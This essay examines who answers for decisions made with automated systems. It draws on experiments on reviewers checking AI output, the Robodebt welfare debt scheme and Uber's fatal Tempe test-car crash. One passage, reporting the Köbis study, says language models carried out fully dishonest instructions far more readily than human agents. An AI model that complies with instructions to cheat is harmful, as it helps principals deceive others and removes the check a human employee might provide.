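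Half the participants, chosen at random, read just before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus. The bonus did not improve accuracy. People who could win it rejected slightly more of the AI's figures, including some correct ones, but the difference was too small to matter.

One reason may be that the bonus was small. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the £1.95 fee. Winning also depended on beating other people, so participants who expected to finish in the middle had no reason to try harder. Nobody lost any of the fee for careless work, so the experiment didn't test exposure to loss.

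The difficulty of the task may matter more than what people stand to win or lose, because a person who does not know the relevant rule will miss the error whatever the stakes. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

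Beck and colleagues think participants were already trying hard. Some sent messages about how much the task interested them, and many spent longer on it than the researchers expected. But average accuracy on the seven tables that counted was only about 67%. The figures for four of those tables were wrong, so a participant who rejected every figure would have scored 57%.

People were less likely to correct the AI when they had to type in the right figure, even though that was the only extra work. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Organisations can create the same imbalance when they ask for reasons. If a bank makes a clerk justify only overrides of the model, as Kentucky's law required judges to explain only their disagreements, accepting the model's answer takes less work, and the clerk will do it more often, whether or not the answer is right.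 Requiring a reason for either decision would avoid the problem but take more work.

Sceptics of AI were more accurate, and attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the idea that people check more when they think an error is likely. It suggests that an organisation might gain more from choosing its reviewers carefully than from offering them a small bonus.

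### Answering for results or for reasoning

The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment behaved differently depending on what they had to answer for. An employer can similarly choose between conduct exposure and outcome exposure. Psychologists call the corresponding duties process accountability and outcome accountability.

Most early evidence favoured holding people accountable for how they reach a judgment rather than for its outcome. In *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked people to judge the attitudes of others. People who expected to explain how they reached their judgments made better ones. Those who expected to be assessed only on their results made judgments that varied more but were no more accurate. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player,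 because it adds pressure but no guidance.

Kupfer and colleagues cite this research to suggest that their statement of responsibility may have failed because it made participants think about the outcome. That explanation is not very convincing, because the researchers had also told participants to expect questions about their reasoning.

A much longer experiment gave the opposite result. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, participants gave probabilities for up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They could revise a forecast at any time until the answer was known.

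All the forecasters received the same training in forecasting, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of accountability. One group answered only for accuracy, another only for the quality of their reasoning, and a third for both equally. The researchers promised the reasoning-only group that bad luck would not hurt their scores. Half of a reasoning score came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's written justifications, and the other half came from how often they updated their forecasts, how many links they included, how many news stories they opened and how many comments they wrote.

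Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The table shows scores for each group's average forecast. Its middle column converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on a yes-or-no question to get the same score.

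| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the right answer | Readings of a justification that led the reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.297 | 61% | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 59% | 10.6% |

The group that answered for accuracy did best, beating the reasoning group by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Among individual forecasters, the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the accuracy group moved ahead on later ones. People seem to have needed time to learn from their results, which may be why experiments lasting a single session found no benefit. The reasoning group's justifications, however, persuaded more readers to change their forecasts. Such changes improved the forecasts about 85% of the time, whichever group wrote the justification.

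Chang and colleagues also report a much worse score, 0.411, for forecasters who were not accountable for anything. That comparison is weaker because those forecasters came from a separate pool, had no training and received no feedback on their results. Training seems to have made little difference, since untrained people who were accountable for accuracy did as well as trained ones. But without feedback, the forecasters who were not accountable had little chance to learn from their mistakes, so accountability may explain only part of the difference in scores.

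The tournament shows that outcome exposure can work well when people make many similar judgments and soon learn whether each was right, and when the score penalizes mistakes in both directions fairly. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30%, her expected Brier score is 0.42. If she reports 10% or 50%, it rises to 0.50 either way, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A rule that charges a clerk only for defaults does not penalize both kinds of mistake.

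Automated lending meets neither condition. Even if the bank lent to a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse, a default might take years to appear, and a clerk would have to wait that long for a score on their decisions.

The tournament also does not show that conduct exposure generally works badly. In every group, forecasters who reported using the training guidelines more were more accurate, but the people with the strongest incentive to follow the guidelines were not. A likely explanation is that the score rewarded signs of good reasoning, such as opening news stories, which people can produce without reasoning any better. The researchers did not tell forecasters exactly which signs they counted, but they acknowledge that a different measure might have produced better results. A bank that counts how many files its clerks open would have the same problem.

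It also matters who will hear the reasons. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. People who know can give the audience what it wants. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) suggests that managers who use algorithms may do this too, and that guessing what a third party would prefer can make a decision worse. If a clerk's supervisor chose the credit model and is proud of it, the clerk will probably agree with the model more often when they must explain each decision to that supervisor. An appeal panel with no attachment to the model would be a better audience.

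### Cheating through a machine

Sharing a task with a machine may also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the numbers themselves, about 95% were honest.

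Other participants had a machine report for them. Some gave it explicit rules for what to report after each roll, and about three-quarters of them remained honest. Another group could only set a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit, and just 12–16% of them chose complete honesty.

The money at stake was the same in every version, so a difference in incentives cannot explain the result. The versions differed in how directly people had to ask for a lie. Writing a rule to report a six after rolling a two requires spelling out the lie, while moving a slider towards profit does not. By Walton's standard, the person with the slider authored an important part of the result, because they chose its aim and could foresee what would follow, though they probably did not feel they had authored a lie.

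That last step is an inference, because the experiments measured dishonesty, not how responsible people felt. Another possible explanation is that offering "profit" as one end of the scale may have made it look like a permitted choice, just as Kentucky's recommendation gave judges permission to be lenient. Both explanations may be partly right, since official permission can make a decision feel like someone else's.

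The researchers also had people give written instructions to human agents and to language models. The models were much more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human employee might refuse a manager's improper request, and that check is lost when the manager gives the work to a compliant machine.

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) reports that people see users as less responsible for racially biased decisions when an AI contributed to them. Kupfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Langer and others in which people saw an automated ranking of job candidates either before or after reading about the candidates. Those who saw the ranking first were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their ability. Showing the ranking second requires little from an employer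 except time, and it may help recruiters feel that the choice is theirs.

However, people who feel responsible may still not pay attention. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a study of people using self-driving cars. Participants overall said they accepted responsibility for operating the car, but those who trusted it more were less likely to stay aware of the road.

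### What people can lose in a laboratory

Researchers cannot ethically take away a participant's job or licence, so the losses in these experiments are small. The responsible group in *Check the box!* expected to have to explain their decisions, but the researchers never asked them to. A person who ignores a threat of mild embarrassment might still respond to the penalties courts impose on lawyers. Large penalties could also have effects that small ones don't, such as making people hide their mistakes or refuse to decide.

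These experiments also have no real victims. The applicants in *Check the box!* were imaginary, so nobody was harmed when a participant overlooked a good one. If Vallor and Vierkant are right that people learn responsibility by facing those they have harmed, the experiments leave out much of what would make a person careful.

Other features of a laboratory may hide the effect of accountability. Participants know that researchers are watching them, so even those in a control group may feel they will have to answer for their work. Wilkins tried to reduce this problem by having 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was recording their data. The two groups shared different amounts with the automated partner, and the players' and the partner's scores differed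 as a result. But the groups did not differ significantly in their combined score or in how prepared people felt to justify their decisions. Expecting an interview seems to have changed how people worked with the machine without clearly improving the result.

Laboratory experiments also make checking unusually rewarding. In *Check the box!*, the dashboard was wrong about three applicants out of every ten, and participants had up to ten minutes to find them. If the bank's model instead wrongly refused one applicant in a hundred, and a clerk needed ten minutes to read each file properly, the clerk would need nearly seventeen hours, on average, to find one mistake. Few people would keep that up because of a sentence in their instructions, particularly if their manager also counted how many letters they sent each day.

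## Officials in Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, many of whom owed nothing. Unlike the laboratory experiments, the case involved real victims and decision-makers whose careers were at stake. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, questioned those decision-makers and reported in July 2023 on what they had known.

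### How averaging created false debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the weeks when they have no work. Employers' reports to the tax office showed only a person's total pay over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared the two kinds of record, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). If the totals differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If they did not, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights and counted the result as their income.

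Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then loses her job. She earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the financial year, correctly reports this, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $200. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. Someone earning $1,000 would receive a benefit of $100, so the system calculates that she was overpaid by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights. It issues a debt of $5,200, plus a 10% penalty of $520, although she owes nothing. She gets the same debt if she logs in and correctly confirms that she earned $26,000 that year.

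Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income. Officials had used it occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence. But according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an internal analysis in 2014 had already found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand. Some of those people may still have owed money, but a different amount. Peter Whiteford, a professor who warned about averaging in 2017, told the ANU Reporter that he had thought "they can't possibly have done that" at the time.

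### Who had to disprove a debt

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new plan covered 866,857 discrepancies and aimed to involve staff as little as possible, so recipients had to establish the facts instead.

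The woman in the example would have needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Her employer might have closed. The department had left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated.

People who never saw a letter got debts too. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond, and many former recipients had probably moved since the department recorded their addresses. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

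### How the plan got through Cabinet

The idea came from officials in the Human Services compliance branch, who were under pressure to review more cases. They were not lawyers, and they misread a provision that allowed averaging in particular circumstances. The Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew at the time their plan was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, warned that debts calculated this way might be inconsistent with the legislation.

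Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services that December, had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat" and wanted savings. In February 2015, he was told in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and consider the necessary change. Such a law would have had to retroactively alter what people had been entitled to receive, and it would have met strong opposition. Within two weeks, a draft Cabinet proposal stated that no new law was necessary. The version ministers considered in March stated that the department would not change how it assessed income, and it did not mention averaging.

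The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the legal position had changed. It also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. He stood to gain politically from a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, saw the same proposal, but the Commission found that she was entitled to trust it.

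The officials below them knew more. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew that the plan still relied on averaging and that Social Services thought this required legislation. The Royal Commission found that he deliberately set out to mislead Cabinet. Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, said her failure to correct the proposal was an oversight, but the Royal Commission concluded that she knew it was misleading and kept quiet because Morrison wanted the plan and the savings depended on averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had received an unequivocal legal warning in January. The Royal Commission accepted that she did not know averaging would go ahead, but found that she avoided asking too closely because the minister wanted the proposal.

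By Walton's standard, Cabinet authorised Robodebt but did not author it. Walton's recruiter could at least have asked what "high performer" meant, but ministers whose only information was the proposal had no reason to ask about averaging, because the proposal stated that nothing was changing.

### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, had the power to order a full review. He made the system easier to use and required a manual step before averaging, but did not change averaging itself or the burden of proof. The Royal Commission accepted that he wanted to improve the system and that he thought Cabinet's decision bound him, but found that he was also trying to save face. By July he knew of at least two suicides where the families had said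 the scheme was a factor.

In early January 2017, an acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told staff to stop working on the request because she feared that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, would discover that the scheme was unlawful. It also found that she stopped the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers from delivering a critical report her department had commissioned, partly to protect her own reputation.

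Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer, knew that her staff had found only weak arguments for averaging. She could have recommended in writing that the department get independent advice. The Royal Commission inferred that she made no such recommendation because her superiors did not want to hear it. At Social Services, a lawyer who had worked on the 2014 warning now advised, under pressure, that averaging was acceptable as a "last resort". Wilson withheld the 2014 warning from the Ombudsman. When he pressed for it, her department handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017, the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information.

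A tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal. It corrected the debts of the people who had won and kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

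Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell at Human Services, said she had asked Musolino more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, and that Musolino had assured her it was. The Royal Commission thought Leon might have welcomed an honest answer. But that answer would have raised the question of why Musolino had not given it the year before.

An invented example shows why it is hard to speak up after staying silent. Suppose a lawyer loses 10 units of career prospects by giving unwelcome advice, and 50 if she keeps quiet and someone later finds out. She does better by speaking up only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. A year later, speaking up would also reveal her earlier silence and lose her another 20 units, so the chance would have to be above 60%. If a new boss welcomes the advice, she no longer loses the original 10, but the chance still has to be above 40%. The threat of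 punishment for past silence can therefore prolong it. An employer could reduce the penalty for people who correct themselves early, but this would also make the first silence less risky.

The scheme ended because two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings without a ruling. But it also asked for advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence. In November, the government conceded the second case and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

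### Two people who objected

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, had warned her supervisor, a help desk and two directors about the scheme. On 25 January 2017, Campbell told staff by email that the way the department assessed income had not changed. Taylor wrote to her the same day. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her as describing "a very dramatic change" over the previous 18 months. She believed others were misleading Campbell. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor resigned that July, feeling she had "no other option".

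Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubts about the scheme's legality from early 2017. Her superiors refused her request to seek outside advice, and the department obtained the Clayton Utz opinion only after a more senior colleague ordered it. AAP's report on the later conduct findings describes an intimidating leadership under which employees felt unable to raise problems.

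Neither woman had the authority to stop the scheme, but Campbell did. In September 2017 she moved to run Social Services. She later took a defence job that paid nearly $1 million a year, according to The New Daily's *Bureaucrat’s days numbered, as Robodebt reveals bigger issues* (2023).

### What it cost and who paid

In 2020, the government announced it would refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off $1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action for $112 million. The lawyers later reopened that settlement because the Royal Commission had uncovered new information. In June 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further $548.5 million, as SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports. About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each.

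SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The written-off debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so the total apparently includes debts the government never had a right to collect. Even so, the scheme was meant to save money and lost a great deal. The compensation comes from public funds, not from the officials.

In August 2026, the company that had financed the class action appealed over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026). The following month, Parliament passed a bill to protect the victims' payments, listed in OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The payments would be exempt from tax and from income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the income-test exemption, the compensation might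 have reduced the victims' benefits.

The consequences for individuals came slowly. In September 2024, the Public Service Commissioner found that Campbell had breached the service's code of conduct 12 times and Leon 13 times. The New Daily (2024) reports that Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice and to respond adequately to whistleblowers. SBS News adds that ten other officials had breached the code, but the report did not name them. These findings are a form of conduct exposure, but an employer cannot demote or dismiss someone who has already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials. Campbell had lost pay earlier, when the government stood her down after the Royal Commission reported.

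The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. It said in June 2024 that an investigation was unlikely to produce significant new evidence, according to The New Daily (2024). It began one in April 2025, examined the six and heard from more than 40 witnesses in total. In March 2026, the NACC found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four (Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Catherine Halbert) of corrupt conduct. It applied a legal definition of corruption and did not re-examine the whole scheme, so its decision about Campbell is compatible with her breaches of the code.

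The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not admit some of their key statements. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses before an anti-corruption commission must answer questions even if their answers incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. This gave the public a fuller account of what happened but weakened the threat of punishment. The article concludes that it is unclear what either official will suffer beyond damage to their reputation.

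These penalties would have been too distant to deter most people in 2015. Under the four-year delay that British regulators now require for bankers' bonuses, a bonus for the Cabinet decision would have been paid in March 2019, eight months before the government conceded.

### Whether Robodebt was an accountability sink

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a procedure that leaves nobody able to answer for a decision. Vallor and Vierkant's airline desk agent follows such a procedure, since the people who wrote the airline's policy never hear from the stranded passengers. Davies is concerned that these procedures keep complaints from reaching anyone who could act on them.

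Robodebt fits this description well for people with debts. The website did not explain its figures, and the staff they managed to reach had orders to send them back to it. If they appealed and won, the department corrected that one debt but kept the rule. Each authority above them relied on another. Ministers defended the scheme by citing the Ombudsman, who had relied on a letter in which Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, said that the system met legal requirements. Pratt had relied on his staff without checking, although his own department held the advice that contradicted the letter. British financial regulation tries to prevent this by making firms name the responsible manager in advance.

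But the idea fits the senior officials less well. Social Services' lawyers gave the right answer in 2014, before the scheme existed, so some people could have answered for the decision but avoided doing so. Officials also created much of the procedure that protected them, by removing mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal and leaving legal advice in draft. Saying that the system left nobody accountable would excuse them too easily. The Royal Commission used its powers to demand emails and question witnesses, and traced many of the choices to named people. Most of them were senior, whereas many failures of automation are blamed on the worker closest to the machine.

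### Exposure to ministers

A defender of the officials could say that they had a lot to lose. The Royal Commission described intense pressure to deliver savings, and one official spoke of a fear of giving superiors bad news. The officials were accountable in Bovens's sense, because they had to explain themselves to ministers who could affect their careers. They had exposure but no skin in the game, like a bank clerk whose manager penalises slow work. On this view, the problem was whom they answered to, and heavier penalties from the same ministers would have made them push the scheme harder.

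The record largely supports this explanation, which accounts for why the warnings weakened as they moved up towards the people who could have acted on them. But it does not fully excuse anyone, because Taylor and Lumley objected while working under the same pressure with less power to protect themselves. Officials under pressure to save money also did not have to mislead the Ombudsman.

Making officials answer to recipients instead would create other problems. Some recipients really had been overpaid and would have preferred not to repay the money, and in a democracy officials should normally carry out the lawful policies of elected ministers. More contact with recipients might still help. The Royal Commission recommended that senior staff spend time in front-line work, which Vallor and Vierkant's theory would support. Taylor's example is encouraging, but one officer is weak evidence, and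 Tudge kept the scheme going after learning of the suicides.

The officials were not accountable to anyone independent who could rule on whether the scheme was legal. The tribunal was independent, but the department could treat each ruling as applying to only one case. The Ombudsman depended on officials for information, and they misled him. A Federal Court ruling would have been public and much harder to confine to one person's debt. The two people who sued in 2019 had no influence over any official's career, but they forced the government to obtain a proper legal opinion and give up averaging within the year.

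## The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber paid to watch the car and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat. Vasquez was the worker closest to the machine, unlike the mostly senior officials blamed for Robodebt, and she was the only person prosecutors charged.

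### What the car detected

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet ahead. The system tracked her until impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

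| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
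| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but after each reclassification the system had no record that she had moved. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians trying to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators often encountered them and trained for them.

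Uber's engineers had also restricted the braking. If preventing a collision would take very hard braking, the system waited one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. The car covered about 63 feet in that second, and the system did not alert the operator during it. If the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, the system slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

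The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. The car's automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked, but a track test in Britain with a dummy pushing a bicycle gave similar results.

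By Walton's standard, Uber's engineers authored much of the car's failure to brake. They had accepted slower reactions to real emergencies in exchange for fewer false alarms, and they relied on the operator to step in when the car reacted too slowly.

### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez had put her own phone at the bottom of the centre console, and it streamed a television show for the whole trip. The car's inward-facing camera showed her looking down in that direction for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

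The phone was out of the camera's view, so the evidence that she was watching the show comes from her gaze and the streaming records. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded problems, but the tablet's data show that she was not.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time. Nothing blocked the view, and investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than the car's video suggests. Herzberg had also taken a risk by crossing in front of a car away from a crosswalk, and she had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

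### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez started training in 2017, each test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record the system's mistakes on a laptop. That autumn, Uber gave both jobs to one person and replaced the laptop with the tablet. It told investigators that this was an operational decision that let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees heard the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, though Uber denies that cost was a factor. Managers were pressing operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

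The second operator had been a check on the first. Two operators whom Uber dismissed for taking photographs on duty told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Vasquez's supervisor never reviewed any video of her. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put a second operator back in each car.

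The unit developing the cars had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety without experience in safety management. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture had led to poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a failure to guard against their complacency. It listed these as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

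In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds that ranking puzzling because the same investigation explains why a person would stop paying attention on a route she had already completed 72 times without trouble. The objection has some force, since the NTSB itself calls her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and says people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But the agency has no power to assign blame, and a probable cause can simply be the failure closest to the event. Its six recommendations were addressed to Uber, federal and state authorities, and an association of state officials, and none concerned how operators should behave.

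### Who paid

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within eleven days. The settlement avoided a lawsuit that might have set a precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car (Fortune, 2018). The company stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Arizona programme.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a March 2019 letter, she wrote that she had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019). She returned the case for a decision about Vasquez and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. The letter gives no reasons for clearing Uber, so any explanation is a guess. It may have been an example of the problem of many hands, in which no single employee had been careless enough for a crime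 because different people had chosen the braking rules, the staffing and the level of supervision.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reports. Under the plea agreement, the conviction would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. She had already lost her job when Uber shut down in Tempe.

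Vasquez's case is an example of moral luck. The 18 operators whom Uber caught using their phones had broken the same rule, and Uber's harshest penalty for any of them was dismissal. Vasquez may have been more distracted than most of them, but her case became a homicide because someone walked into the road while she was looking down. The final charge, endangerment, was closer to conduct exposure, because in Arizona it means recklessly creating a serious risk, whether or not anyone is hurt.

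Uber also paid the victim's family and lost months of testing, so it had some exposure. But the loss fell on the company as a whole, and no executive or engineer faced charges.

### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the moral crumple zone after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its designers.

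One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators had to judge its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the blockage that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

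In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. They raised the plane's nose when they needed to lower it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning, which then started again each time they lowered the nose. Many news reports focused on the pilots' confusion and mentioned these technical problems late or not at all.

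Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and because investigators had spent months on the cause before the public heard about the overdoses. A crumple zone is more likely to form when an accident makes the news immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

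The Tempe crash met both conditions. Within days, television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that Vasquez, the backup driver, might face charges. Elish discusses the crash as a likely crumple zone, but she wrote before the final report established how much of the trip Vasquez had spent looking away.

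Vasquez is harder to excuse than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. She only had to look through the windscreen. She had a working brake, she knew that Uber banned phones, and watching the road was her job. Anyone can lose concentration, but she placed the phone in the console before setting off and kept turning to it for more than half an hour. Excusing her completely would mean treating her as if she had no choice, when she was an adult who had accepted responsibility for other people's safety.

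The other reading starts with the job, which required Vasquez to sit alone at night, ready to take over from a car that almost never needed her. During the 39 minutes before the crash, the car prompted her to take control once, for a few seconds. Like the bank's clerk, she had less reason to expect trouble the better the machine performed. She already risked dismissal and prosecution, but this did not keep her eyes on the road. Uber knew that operators used their phones, had cameras that could have caught her, and chose to remove the colleague who might have stopped her.

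These readings are compatible. Vasquez was at fault for being distracted by her phone, and she also absorbed blame for decisions others made about the brakes, the staffing and the supervision. If she had only been daydreaming, she would fit Elish's description almost perfectly. Some penalty was fair because she chose the distraction, but her choice does not explain why only she faced one.

### Control, information and time

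The case suggests that a person's exposure is fair and useful only in proportion to their control over the result, the information they have and the time they have to use it. Suppose someone receives a penalty *L* whenever a system causes harm. The chance of harm is *b* if they are careless and *a* if they are as careful as anyone could be. Being careful reduces their expected penalty by (*b* − *a*) × *L*, which is the useful part of the exposure. The remaining *a* × *L* penalizes them for harm they cannot prevent.

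Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in a year. Its overseer can cut that to 1.5% by being as careful as a person can sustain for a year, while the company can cut it to 0.2% by fixing the brakes and adding a second overseer. If the penalty for causing harm is 100 and falls on the overseer, being careful reduces their expected loss from 2 to 1.5. If it falls on the company, making those changes reduces its expected loss from 2 to 0.2. The penalty therefore prevents more harm, and is less unjust, when it falls on the company.

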